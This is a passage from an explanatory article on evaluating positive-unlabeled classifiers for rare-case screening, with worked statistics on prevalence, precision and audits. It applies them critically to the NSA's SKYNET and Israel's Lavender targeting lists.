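Both lists must cover the same population over the same period, and being on one must not affect the chance of being on the other. If the agencies share tips, the overlap might rise to 120, and the estimate would drop to 1,000. If they work in mostly different regions, an overlap of 20 would give 6,000. If half of the people on both lists go unmatched, perhaps because their names are spelled differently, the estimate doubles. People put on the first list by mistake also raise the estimate, because they lengthen the list without adding true cases that the second agency could also find.

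The two lists can be dependent even when the agencies never communicate. In the earlier two-group example, investigators had confirmed 36% of the cases in group A and 4% in group B. Suppose the second agency, working independently, finds 27% of the cases in A and 3% in B. The expected overlap is about 98 people, and the formula gives about 1,220 cases instead of the true 2,000. Both lists contain mostly people who are easy to find, so each list looks more complete than it is.

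Applying the formula to each group separately would correct this in principle, but the expected overlap in group B is only about one person, far too few for a useful estimate. With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them. They still need an assumption about cases that appear on no list, because someone who avoids every agency contributes nothing to the overlap, however many lists there are.

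### Carrying a prevalence over from elsewhere

Many developers will be unable to do any of this and will use a published prevalence estimate instead. Even if that estimate was accurate for the population researchers studied, it may be wrong for the population the model screens.

Prevalence depends on where it is measured because populations differ. A disease may affect 5% of patients at a specialist clinic and 0.2% of the public. If the difference comes from a known characteristic such as age, a developer can reweight the published rates to match the local population. Reweighting by age is not enough if people of the same age also have different risks in the two places.

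Prevalence also changes over time. When the number of cases is steady, it depends on how many new cases appear each year and how long each one lasts. With 500 new cases a year lasting four years each, there are 2,000 at any time. A treatment that cures people in two years would eventually cut that to 1,000, even though just as many people fall ill each year.

Screening also lowers the prevalence. Suppose investigators follow up all 10,000 flags in the invented population and remove the 1,600 cases they find. The remaining 998,400 people include 400 cases, a prevalence of 0.04%. A new model with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of under 4% in the next round, but a developer who still assumed the original prevalence of 0.2% would expect 16%.

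The prevalence estimate must also define a case the same way the model does. A survey might report the share of people who have ever committed benefit fraud, while the model looks for people who are committing it now. An estimate might also count claims instead of claimants. Official definitions can change abruptly, as they did when the United States designated drug cartels as terrorist organizations.

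A developer can detect a change in prevalence from the flag rate if cases and non-cases each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed, an assumption known as label shift. Recall and the false positive rate then stay constant, and the Rogan-Gladen formula converts the new flag rate into a new prevalence. But if prevalence in the invented population rose by half, from 0.2% to 0.3%, the flag rate would rise only from 1% to 1.08%. The flag rate would rise by the same amount if a small change in the behavior of non-cases raised the false positive rate from 0.84% to 0.92%.

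## Measuring accuracy without confirmed negatives

A developer with confirmed cases and confirmed non-cases can evaluate a model by counting its mistakes. With PU data, the developer can count only the people the model flags and the confirmed cases among them. In the invented population, the model flags 10,000 people, including 320 of the 400 confirmed cases.

The first count gives the flag rate (q), which is 1%. The second gives a recall (γ) of 80%, provided that SCAR holds, that every name on the list is correctly labeled and that the model didn't train on these names. With 400 names, the margin of sampling error is about 4 percentage points. If the developer could hold back only 100 names from training, the margin would be about 8 points.

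The false positive rate and precision both depend on how many of the 10,000 flagged people are non-cases, which neither count shows.

### From recall to precision

Cases make up a share α of the population and the model flags a share γ of them, so flagged cases make up αγ of the population. Dividing by the share of the population that the model flags gives a formula that Jain and colleagues also use:

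precision = αγ / q

Precision is prevalence times recall, divided by the flag rate, which is Bayes' theorem from the first section. In the invented population, it is 0.002 × 0.8 / 0.01, or 16%. The developer can measure the flag rate and estimate the recall, but still needs the prevalence.

Recall can't exceed 100%, so precision can't exceed α/q, the number of cases divided by the number of flags. With 2,000 cases and 10,000 flags, even a perfect ranking has a precision of 20%. This ceiling holds whether or not the SCAR assumption does. A vendor who claims a precision of 50% on 10,000 flags is therefore claiming that the population contains at least 5,000 cases.

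The table applies these formulas to the three prevalences from the previous section. The model flags the same 10,000 people in each row, and SCAR holds. The false positive rate is (q − αγ) / (1 − α).

| Prevalence | Ceiling on precision | Precision, all flags | Precision, people not already known | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.96% |
| 0.2% | 20% | 16% | 13% | 0.84% |
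| 0.5% | 50% | 40% | 38% | 0.60% |

The two counts are consistent with any precision from 3.2% to 100%. At least 320 of the 10,000 flagged people are cases because they are on the confirmed list, so precision is at least 3.2%. But all 10,000 could be cases. With a recall of 80%, the population would then contain 12,500 cases, a prevalence of 1.25%.

The false positive rate is much less uncertain. Even if all 9,680 flagged people who aren't on the list were non-cases, the rate would be only 0.97%. A developer can therefore truthfully report a false positive rate below 1% without knowing whether most of the flags are right or nearly all of them are wrong.

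### Precision among people not already known

An agency gains nothing from a flag on someone it has already confirmed, so the fourth column of the table leaves out the 320 confirmed cases. At a prevalence of 0.2%, leaving them out only lowers precision from 16% to 13%, as the first section showed. At 0.05%, the population has only 500 cases, and investigators have already confirmed 400. The model finds 80 new cases, and precision falls from 4% to 0.8%, or one new case for every 121 people investigated.

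Some developers treat every unlabeled person as a non-case when they evaluate a model, as the naive method does in training. This makes precision 3.2% (320 of 10,000) and assumes that the model has found no new cases. The result also depends on how many cases investigators have confirmed. If they had confirmed 800 of the 2,000 cases instead of 400, the same flags would have a measured precision of 6.4%. In their tests, Jain and colleagues found that the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across thresholds, had much larger errors than the AUC when both were left uncorrected. They recommend reporting the corrected figures alongside the raw ones.

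### What the counts do settle

The ratio γ/q can be calculated without knowing the prevalence. It is 80 in the invented population, so under SCAR a flagged person is 80 times as likely to be a case as an average member of the population. But the developer can't turn this ratio into a probability without the prevalence. A flagged person's chance of being a case would be 4% if the prevalence were 0.05%, and 40% if it were 0.5%.

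Recall on held-out confirmed cases is enough to compare models that flag the same number of people. If an agency can investigate 10,000 people and has two models to choose from, the developer can take the 10,000 highest-scoring people from each and count the held-out confirmed cases among them. If SCAR holds, the model with the higher recall also has the higher precision, whatever the prevalence.

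When models flag different numbers of people, developers often compare them by γ²/q, which equals precision times recall divided by prevalence. The invented model scores 0.8² / 0.01, or 64. A model that flagged 20,000 people and caught 88% of cases would score 39. Since prevalence is the same for both, the first model has the higher product of precision and recall. The score can't show whether either model is good enough to use.

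### Why the AUC says so little

Developers of PU models usually measure the AUC by comparing confirmed cases with people drawn from the whole population or the unlabeled pool. Some of those people are cases too, which makes the model look slightly worse than it is. If the comparison person is a case, which happens with probability α, the confirmed case has only an even chance of scoring higher. Otherwise its chance is the true AUC. Therefore:

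measured AUC = α/2 + (1 − α) × true AUC

true AUC = (measured AUC − α/2) / (1 − α)

(This is the earlier correction for wrong names with the purity set to 100%. If the comparison group leaves out confirmed cases, α should be the share of cases in that group.)

A measured AUC of 0.90 corrects to 0.944 at a prevalence of 10%, but only to 0.901 at 0.2%. When cases are rare, the correction is negligible, so a developer can report a nearly correct AUC without knowing the prevalence. But for the same reason, the AUC is of almost no use for estimating the prevalence, and precision remains unknown.

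Suppose the scores follow bell curves and the model flags the top 1% of the population. With a measured AUC of 0.90, it would catch about 30% of cases. Its precision would be about 1.5% at a prevalence of 0.05%, 6% at 0.2% and 14% at 0.5%. The corrected AUC would be between 0.900 and 0.902 at all three prevalences.

### Bounds from a range of prevalences

A developer who can't defend a single prevalence may still be able to defend a range. Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to turn such a range into bounds on a model's performance:

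1. Rank everyone by score and choose a cut-off.
2. Find the share of confirmed cases above the cut-off and put a confidence interval around it. Under SCAR, this interval also applies to hidden cases.
3. Assume a number of hidden cases and multiply it by each end of the interval. This gives the lowest and highest number of hidden cases above the cut-off.
4. Count the remaining unlabeled people above the cut-off as wrong flags.
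5. Repeat for every cut-off to get upper and lower ROC and precision-recall curves.

The method requires only the number of hidden cases above and below the cut-off, so it doesn't have to identify them. In the invented population, the interval for recall is roughly 76% to 84%. The model therefore flags between 1,216 and 1,344 of the 1,600 hidden cases. Adding the 320 confirmed cases gives a precision between 15.4% and 16.6%.

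Now suppose the developer knows only that prevalence lies between 0.05% and 0.5%. Then the number of hidden cases is between 100 and 4,600, precision is between 4% and 42%, and the false positive rate is between 0.58% and 0.96%. Collecting more confirmed cases would narrow the interval for recall, but nearly all the uncertainty about precision comes from prevalence.

Claesen and colleagues proved that, for any model that ranks better than chance, underestimating prevalence makes performance look worse and overestimating it makes performance look better. Performance calculated at the low and high ends of a prevalence range therefore gives valid lower and upper bounds, as long as the range includes the true prevalence and SCAR holds.

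Claesen and colleagues tested the method on a standard dataset of forest types with 20,000 positives and 20,000 negatives. They labeled only 1,000 of the positives, so about half of the unlabeled examples were positive. The bounds stayed close to the true curves even when the assumed share of hidden positives varied by 20% in either direction. The bounds were wider for precision than for the ROC curve, particularly at low recall, and they warn that precision-recall estimates are of limited use with only a rough idea of the prevalence. A screener looking for rare cases is unlikely to know the prevalence to within 20%.

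Claesen and colleagues also argue that which model has the higher AUC can depend on the assumed prevalence. In their example, two models have AUCs of 72.5% and 73.2% if the pool contains no hidden cases, but 75.5% and 74.7% if hidden cases make up a tenth of it. The second pair conflicts with the AUC correction, which gives 75.0% and 75.8%. The correction applies the same formula to every model, so it can't change their order, as Wang and colleagues prove. It isn't clear what caused the switch in the example.

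Prevalence can still change which model an agency should use. Suppose a missed case does as much harm as 20 wrong flags. One model is the invented one, and a stricter model flags only 1,000 people and catches 40% of cases:

| True cases | Harm from the invented model | Harm from the stricter model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11,600 | 6,800 |
| 2,000 | 16,400 | 24,200 |

The unit is one wrong flag. The agency should use the stricter model with 500 cases and the less strict one with 2,000.

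### Choosing a model without negatives

Most PU researchers have avoided these difficulties by testing on data where they know every label. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* reviewed 51 papers that proposed PU methods between 2002 and 2021. In 42 of them, the researchers took a fully labeled dataset and hid some of the training labels but kept every test label. They could then calculate any measure exactly, but only 5 of the 51 papers reported precision and only 7 reported recall. The F-measure, which combines the two, was the most common, and accuracy was second.

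Twelve of the papers used real PU data. Nine of these were about choosing a few promising candidates for expensive follow-up, such as genes to test in a laboratory. Precision matters most for this purpose, but only four of the nine reported it.

Researchers can reasonably use true labels to test a finished model, but using them to choose the model is harder to justify, because the developer of a real screen couldn't do the same. Wang and colleagues found that many PU methods rely on a validation set (data for choosing settings or deciding when to stop training) that includes labeled negatives. To find out how much this helps, they chose each method's settings both with true labels and with PU data alone.

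The difference was usually small. On the first version of CIFAR-10, choosing settings with true labels instead of the better-suited PU measure added less than three percentage points to the accuracy of every method except Holistic-PU. Its accuracy was 82% with true labels and 50%, no better than guessing, with the PU measure.

Wang and colleagues propose two measures that need no confirmed negatives. One, proxy accuracy, is twice the prevalence times the recall on held-out confirmed cases, plus the share of the population that the model doesn't flag. Subtracting the prevalence gives the model's actual accuracy. In the invented population, proxy accuracy is 2 × 0.002 × 0.8 + 0.99 = 0.9932, and subtracting 0.002 gives the correct accuracy of 99.12%. Proxy accuracy has the same weakness as ordinary accuracy, because a model that flags nobody gets a higher proxy accuracy of 1.

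Their other measure, proxy AUC, is the uncorrected AUC between confirmed cases and unlabeled people. It can be calculated without knowing the prevalence, and with enough data it ranks models correctly by true AUC. However, it doesn't measure whether a model's cut-off is suitable. On ImageNette, a set of easily distinguished photographs, the versions of a method called VPU selected by proxy AUC had an average AUC of 82% but flagged fewer than one in a thousand positives. On CIFAR-10, the selected versions of another method, P3MIX-E, had an AUC of 93% but flagged every image.

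A screening agency can fix this by ignoring the model's cut-off and investigating as many of the highest-scoring people as it has capacity for. It should also choose the model by recall at that flag rate, since proxy AUC gives equal weight to parts of the ranking that the agency won't use. With only 100 held-out cases, though, a difference of a few percentage points in recall could easily be due to chance.

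### Auditing the flagged people

Measuring precision without assuming a prevalence requires investigating some of the people the model flags. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* describes checking the true labels of at least some of them as the ideal approach. The Israeli military reportedly checked a sample of the people Lavender flagged before relying on the system.

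Suppose investigators draw 300 of the 10,000 flagged people at random and find that 48 are cases. The estimated precision is 16%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. This calculation doesn't rely on SCAR or a prevalence estimate, but investigators do have to establish each sampled person's true status. To estimate precision among people not already known, the agency should sample from the 9,680 flagged people who aren't on the list.

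If SCAR holds, the audit also gives an estimate of the prevalence, because the precision formula works in reverse:

prevalence = precision × q / γ

With a precision of 16%, a flag rate of 1% and a recall of 80%, the prevalence is 0.2%. The margin of error on precision gives a range of about 0.15% to 0.25%. This estimate takes 300 investigations, while a random audit of the whole population would take 31,000 but give a narrower range. However, the estimate depends on the measured recall being right. In the earlier example where investigators had mostly found cases in group A, true precision was 12% and true recall was 60%, but measured recall was 80%. The formula would then give a prevalence of 0.15%, or 1,500 cases instead of 2,000.

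Even if SCAR does not hold, the audit shows about 1,600 cases among the flagged people, so the population has at least about that many.

The sample has to be random. Investigators naturally start with the highest-scoring people, and under the bell curves about 780 of the top 1,000 would be cases. An agency that reported this as the model's precision would claim 78%, when the figure for all 10,000 flags is 16%. Investigators may also overrate weak evidence when they know that the model flagged someone. Mixing in some unflagged people without telling investigators who was flagged would help to reveal this bias.

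An audit also measures precision only at the threshold in use. If the agency raises the threshold, it can estimate the new precision from the audited people who are still flagged, but lowering the threshold adds people whom nobody has audited. If the agency doubled the number of flags to 20,000, the bell curves imply that the additional 10,000 people would include only about 150 cases, or 1.5%. Precision over all flags would fall from 16% to about 9%. An agency that assumed the audited figure still applied would expect 3,200 cases and find about 1,750.

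### Auditing the unflagged people

Auditing the people a model flags can't show how many cases it misses. To estimate that number without assuming SCAR, investigators have to check people the model didn't flag, nearly all of whom are non-cases.

Suppose screeners check a random 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged people and find no cases. If a share p of unflagged people are cases, the chance of finding none in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Here 3/3,000 is 0.1%, so at 95% confidence the model may still be missing up to about 990 cases. If the model catches 1,600 cases, its recall could be as low as 62%.

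The invented model actually misses 400 cases, or about one in 2,500 unflagged people. A sample of 3,000 unflagged people would contain 1.2 missed cases on average, and about three samples in ten would contain none. Finding exactly one would give an estimate of 330 missed cases, with a very wide margin of error. To bring the upper limit down to 100 missed cases, investigators would have to check about 30,000 people and find no cases.

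They can find more missed cases by checking people who score just below the threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption, the 10,000 people with the next-highest scores include about 150 of the 400 missed cases, so checking 1,000 of these people should find about 15. The other 250 or so are spread among 980,000 people and include any cases that look nothing like the confirmed ones, which a biased list would lead the model to miss. A sample taken only from near the threshold would therefore give a better estimate of ordinary misses but might not detect a failure of SCAR.

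### Letting the model choose whom to check

Active learning uses investigations to improve a model rather than to measure its accuracy. An algorithm chooses the people whose labels would be most informative, and investigators check them. In *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David (2026) give what they describe as the first theoretical analysis of how many checks this takes with PU data.

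In this setting, a check on a non-case never returns a label. A check on a case confirms it with a fixed probability ω and otherwise returns nothing, like a security investigation that finds no evidence. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate classifiers and checks only people whom the candidates classify differently. Each confirmed case eliminates the candidates that classified that person as a non-case.

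Confirmed cases alone cannot rule out a classifier that flags everyone. When the prevalence is known, the algorithm rules it out by discarding candidate classifiers that flag noticeably more people than there are cases. When the prevalence is unknown, the algorithm first estimates ω and then gradually narrows down the prevalence during training. Not knowing the prevalence adds a term that grows with 1/(α²ω) to the guarantee that Mansouri and colleagues prove.

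1/α² is 100 at a prevalence of 10% and 250,000 at 0.2%. If checks succeed for only a fifth of cases, dividing by ω raises the latter to 1.25 million, more than the entire invented population. The result is an upper limit with unspecified constants, so it doesn't show that an algorithm would need this many checks, but it offers no useful assurance to an agency that can carry out only a few thousand.

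The guarantee also concerns overall error. A guarantee of at most 1% error would be worthless, because a model that flags nobody has an error of only 0.2% in the invented population. The developer could require a much lower error, such as 0.08%, which would allow, say, 400 missed cases and 400 wrong flags. This wouldn't require many more checks, because their number grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks. The larger obstacle is that the proof assumes one of the candidate classifiers is perfect, which is not credible for terrorism.

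Two further assumptions are doubtful in screening. Investigators must be equally likely to confirm every case, which is the SCAR assumption, and the data must be continuous, so that no exact combination of feature values has a positive probability. Records of yes-or-no answers violate the second assumption. Mansouri and colleagues leave open how to handle such records and how to proceed without a perfect classifier.

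Even if active learning improves the model, an agency still has to set aside some investigations to audit a random sample of the people it flags. Active learning picks people because the candidate classifiers disagree about them, so the share of cases among them is not the precision of the final model.

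## Watchlists: SKYNET, Lavender and airline passenger screening

Governments have screened phone users in Pakistan, residents of Gaza and air passengers in Europe to find small numbers of suspected militants or criminals. Leaked slides document an early test of SKYNET, the American program in Pakistan. Most public information about Lavender, the Israeli program in Gaza, comes from unnamed intelligence officers whose account the Israeli military disputes. The EU has published some statistics on passenger screening. None of these sources includes an estimate of how many true cases there were to find, so calculating precision requires either assuming a prevalence or relying on someone's check of the flagged people.

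### SKYNET's seven phones

The US National Security Agency's *SKYNET* (2012), a slide presentation that Edward Snowden leaked, describes an attempt to use mobile phone records to identify couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The agency had linked seven phones to known couriers. It calculated 80 features for each phone from its calls and movements. According to The Intercept (2015), which published the slides, a related presentation listed some of the behavior the program looked for, such as frequent changes of SIM card or handset, overnight trips and visits to airports.

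The test worked as follows:

1. Set aside one of the seven courier phones.
2. Train a model to tell the other six from random Pakistani phones, which the NSA assumed did not belong to targets. It used 100,000 of these.
3. Score the phone that was set aside and compare it with the random phones.
4. Repeat for each of the seven.

The NSA then scored about 55 million phones, which were all those it had seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

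This is the naive method, which treats randomly chosen people as confirmed non-cases. That assumption did little harm here. If 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a random sample of 100,000 had only about a one in six chance of including any of them.

The slides also give a rare real-world comparison between one-class classification and a method that uses the unlabeled pool. The NSA's first detector scored phones by their distance from the average of the known couriers. When it was set to catch half of the couriers, its false alarm rate (the NSA's term for the false positive rate) was 20% or 43%, depending on the features. Even the lower rate would flag 11 million phones. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a false alarm rate of 0.18% after it was trained to separate the couriers from the random phones.

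The first detector did much worse than in earlier experiments once the NSA limited the comparison group to phones that had been in Pakistan, had stayed in the region and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence allies. A real screen would have to sort through these phones, so the earlier experiments probably used non-cases that were too easy to recognize.

### What the false alarm rates imply

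A rate of 0.18% sounds low, but in 55 million phones it means 99,000 false alarms. After the NSA added more training phones, the rate fell to 0.008%, or 4,400 false alarms. Both figures apply at a threshold that misses half of the couriers. The table shows the resulting precision for three assumed numbers of couriers:

| Couriers among the 55 million phones | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
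|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |

If there were 100 couriers, the better model would flag 4,450 phones, of which 50 would belong to couriers, so 88 of every 89 flags would be wrong. The first random forest would produce about 2,000 wrong flags for each courier it found.

The recall is also very uncertain. With seven couriers, a 50% miss rate in effect puts the threshold at the fourth-ranked courier's score. Even if the seven were a random sample of all couriers, the true recall at that threshold could plausibly be anywhere between 18% and 82%. With 100 couriers and 4,400 false alarms, precision would then be between 0.4% and 1.8%. The false alarm rate also depends on that courier's phone, because it is the share of random phones that scored higher. A rate of 0.008% means that only eight in 100,000 did.

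The seven were unlikely to be a random sample, because they were the couriers American intelligence had managed to find. When the NSA grouped phones by similarity, the known couriers' phones mostly ended up together, which suggests that the couriers had similar habits. The test therefore shows that the model can find more couriers of the same kind, but not how many couriers work differently, perhaps by leaving their phones at home. The NSA also counted combinations of phone number and SIM card, so the seven phones may have belonged to fewer than seven people.

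Another of the NSA's measures, mean reciprocal rank, averages one divided by each courier's rank, so a courier in tenth place counts as 0.1. The first random forest scored about 1/10. One courier in second place, another in fifth and five far down the list would produce about that score. The added training phones lowered it to 1/14, although they improved the false alarm rate. With only seven couriers, either change could be partly due to chance. Ranks would also be lower in the full population, where a phone with nine random phones above it among 100,000 would have about 5,000 above it among 55 million.

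### Training phones with "interesting" travel

To get more training phones, the NSA searched its intelligence reports for the word "courier" and collected the phone numbers in them. It then removed numbers that weren't mobile phones and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns.

Both steps weaken the labels. A phone number in a report about couriers may belong to a courier's brother or to someone the courier called, so the added group was probably less pure than the original seven. The travel filter also makes confirmation depend on features the model uses, which violates SCAR. A courier who seldom traveled could not enter the training data this way, even if the evidence against him was strong. Part of the association the model learned between couriers and certain travel patterns would therefore come from the NSA's filter.

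The slides don't specify which phones the NSA held out for testing, so it is unclear how much the filter distorts the 0.008% figure. If the NSA held out only the original seven, the filter affected training but not the test. If it also held out some of the added phones, the test gave the model credit for recognizing the travel patterns that had put those phones on the list.

The NSA had a second piece of evidence that the model worked. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones in the full population, 21 were "tasked", meaning that the agency had already selected them for surveillance. That was 33 times the average of 0.64 tasked phones expected in a random 500. The NSA concluded that it was "on the right track".

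The result shows that the scores were far from random, but being under surveillance is a much broader category than being a courier. A rate of 0.64 in 500 implies that the NSA was already monitoring about 70,000 of the 55 million phones. According to The Intercept, the tasked phones visible on one slide included some that supposedly belonged to al-Qaeda and Taliban members, some that belonged to officers of Pakistan's spy agency, and one labeled only "Sikh Extremist".

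Some of the 21 tasked phones may also have been in the training data. The model trained on the seven couriers alone had only five tasked phones in its top 500. That number rose to 21 after the NSA added phones from its intelligence reports to the training data, and it was probably already monitoring many of those phones. If the NSA didn't remove the added phones before counting, part of the improvement came from the model giving high scores to phones it was trained on.

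Even if all 21 were couriers, the top 500 would still contain 479 other phones. With 100 couriers in the population, the precision of those 500 flags could not exceed 20%.

### The journalist and the drone strikes

One slide shows the highest-scoring phone among those that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The NSA thought the phone probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, and labeled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received his taped messages for broadcast.

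Zaidan probably scored highly because he traveled to the same places as couriers and met some of the same people. Whether flagging him was an error depends on the definition of a case. He carried material from al-Qaeda's leaders to the outside world, so an analyst looking for anyone in contact with them might call the flag a success. It would be a mistake if the analyst wanted only al-Qaeda members, unless the NSA had undisclosed evidence against him. The slide also gives a watchlist number for Zaidan. The Intercept inferred that the government had listed him before SKYNET scored him, so his listing doesn't independently confirm that the model was right.

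The NSA ranked Zaidan first only among phones with one particular travel pattern. A critical Ars Technica article in February 2016 said he had the highest score of all 55 million phones, but the slide doesn't show that.

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic". Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes him as saying that there were very few known terrorists to train and test the model on, and that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its assessment of the model was worthless.

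The first point is clearly right, as the range of 18% to 82% shows. The second is only partly right. The NSA did set each courier's phone aside before testing on it, but according to Popular Science, it trained the model on all of the random phones. If the NSA then measured false alarms on the same 100,000 phones, a random forest could have memorized them as non-targets, and the false alarm rate for the other 54.9 million could be much higher. The NSA could have checked this by counting how many of the 55 million phones passed the threshold, but the slides don't include that number.

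Ars Technica went further and suggested that the program might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people in American drone strikes. No published document directly links the program to any such deaths. Martin Robbins of the Guardian disputed both this article and The Intercept's, as Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reported. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* noted that SKYNET might have been used only for surveillance. Intelligence agencies value couriers as leads, and the CIA found bin Laden's hiding place by tracking one. The NSA also described its results as preliminary. But former NSA director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", so the concern was reasonable even though the slides don't establish that the program led to deaths.

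If there were 100 couriers, a flagged phone would be about 6,000 times as likely as a random one to belong to a courier. An analyst choosing which phones to examine next could manage 89 phones per courier, although thousands of innocent people would still be put under surveillance. A 1% chance of being a courier would be an indefensible reason to attack anyone.

### What is known about Lavender

In February 2023, the head of the artificial intelligence center of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a public talk at Tel Aviv University. The organizers identified him only as Colonel Yoav. He described a system that uses a list of people already incriminated to find "dangerous people". According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he said the system could do in seconds what had previously taken hundreds of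 investigators several weeks, and that the unit's AI tools had produced 200 new targets during the 2021 fighting in Gaza.

In a September 2024 analysis of the presentation, Human Rights Watch reported that the tool used positive-unlabeled learning, with suspected militants as the positives and the rest of the population as the unlabeled pool. It believes the tool was either Lavender or another system built on the same technology. This inference is plausible because the descriptions match closely.

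Most of the detail comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. It relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023 and had been involved with AI targeting. They said that Lavender learned the features of known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The table sets out the basis for each of the main claims:

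| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The military has a tool that finds new suspects from a list of known ones | Documented: the officer's public talk |
| The tool uses positive-unlabeled learning | Human Rights Watch's account of the presentation |
| The tool is Lavender or a close relative | Inferred by Human Rights Watch |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants | Reported: four unnamed officers |
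| A sample check found 90% accuracy | Reported: unnamed officers |
| Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name | Reported: unnamed officers |

The military denies much of this. It told +972 Magazine that no such kill list existed, that it did not use AI to incriminate people, and that an analyst had to examine every target independently. In a later statement to the Guardian, quoted in Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?*, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, suggested that both accounts could be true, since the military may have been describing how officers were supposed to use the tool and the sources what they did in practice. A former military lawyer replied that this gave too much credit to unnamed sources.

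Elliott instead calls the algorithm supervised classification, as does Emelie Andersin in *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, a 2025 legal analysis from the Lieber Institute. The difference has limited importance because the army is unlikely to have had a list of confirmed non-militants, so the "negatives" for a supervised classifier would probably have been unlabeled people.

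Human Rights Watch argues that the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" because so many of the data points are unconfirmed. This is too strong a claim about positive-unlabeled learning in general, which can rank people correctly from unconfirmed data if its assumptions hold. The organization's legal objection doesn't depend on this claim, because the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, and a high score shows only that someone resembles the people on a list.

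### Could 90% of 37,000 be right?

The officers told +972 Magazine that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. The staff found Lavender 90% accurate, and the army then approved it for wide use. If the sample had 300 names, the margin of sampling error would be only about 3 percentage points.

If 90% of the 37,000 people Lavender flagged were true members, it had found 33,300 members. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so members made up at least 1.4% of the population. The total would be higher if Lavender missed any members. At a recall of 80%, for example, there would be about 41,600.

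| True members in Gaza | Share of residents | Highest possible precision for 37,000 flags | Recall needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.9% | 54% | Impossible |
| 25,000 | 1.1% | 68% | Impossible |
| 30,000 | 1.3% | 81% | Impossible |
| 35,000 | 1.5% | 95% | 95% |
| 40,000 | 1.7% | 100% | 83% |
| 60,000 | 2.6% | 100% | 56% |

Hamas had about 20,000 to 30,000 fighters before the war, according to commonly reported estimates, with Israeli figures toward the upper end. Palestinian Islamic Jihad probably had several thousand more. These estimates are rough and may define a fighter differently. If the two groups together had 35,000 members, Lavender would have needed to find 95% of them to reach a precision of 90%. One of the officers said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and didn't know who they were. A model trained on the operatives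 Israel did know about would be unlikely to find nearly all of the others.

If the 90% figure applies to all 37,000, either the armed groups were larger than most estimates or the check counted a broader category than fighters.

### What the sample check measured

+972 Magazine describes the 90% figure in two ways. In one passage it is the accuracy in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas", while in another the remaining 10% are people who weren't members of Hamas's military wing at all. These are very different standards in a territory that Hamas governed, where police officers and civil defense workers were affiliated with its government.

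Suppose there were 25,000 fighters and Lavender found 70% of them. Then 17,500 of the 37,000 people it marked, or 47%, would be fighters, and the other 19,500 would not. The list could still be 90% accurate at identifying people affiliated with Hamas if most of those 19,500 worked for the Hamas government or had some other connection to it. If 90% of the people marked were fighters, by contrast, 3,700 would not be.

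The training data reportedly had the same ambiguity. A source who worked with Lavender's data science team said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. For training, it counted civil defense workers as operatives, along with employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source didn't consider militants. The source expected this to make Lavender more likely to select civilians, because it would learn to treat these workers' communication patterns as signs of militancy. Those civilians would be wrongly listed in the same way as the aid workers in the earlier example.

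The officers' examples of mistakes fit this explanation. They said Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defense workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. The police, civil defense workers and relatives really do communicate like militants, but the others were misidentified, and no improvement to the classifier would fix that.

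The reviewers could not observe whether someone was a militant, so they had to judge from intelligence. If that intelligence included the same calls and contacts that Lavender had used, they may have accepted some of its mistakes. For example, if they accepted every true member Lavender flagged and half of the non-members it flagged, a true precision of 80% would have looked like 90%.

### A threshold that moved

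The sample check and the figure of 37,000 may not even describe the same list. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that 37,000 was the number at the system's peak, and that it changed all the time with the definition of an operative. On days when the army ran out of targets, it attacked people with lower scores. (Andersin's later analysis gives the figure as "at least 37,000", but the officer described it as a maximum.)

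Suppose staff took the sample from an original list of 20,000 names that was 90% accurate, and the army then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 people, half of whom were members. The full list would contain 26,500 members, for a precision of 72%. The 90% figure would have been accurate for a list no longer in use. This scenario would also require far fewer members in the population than 90% precision across the full list, which would make the reported figures easier to reconcile with the estimates of Hamas's size.

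A broader definition has a similar effect but is harder to detect. The officer said that when the military defined operatives more widely, the machine began to flag civil defense workers and police officers. Reviewers who used the broader definition would count these people as correct, so precision could stay at 90% while the share of fighters among those flagged fell.

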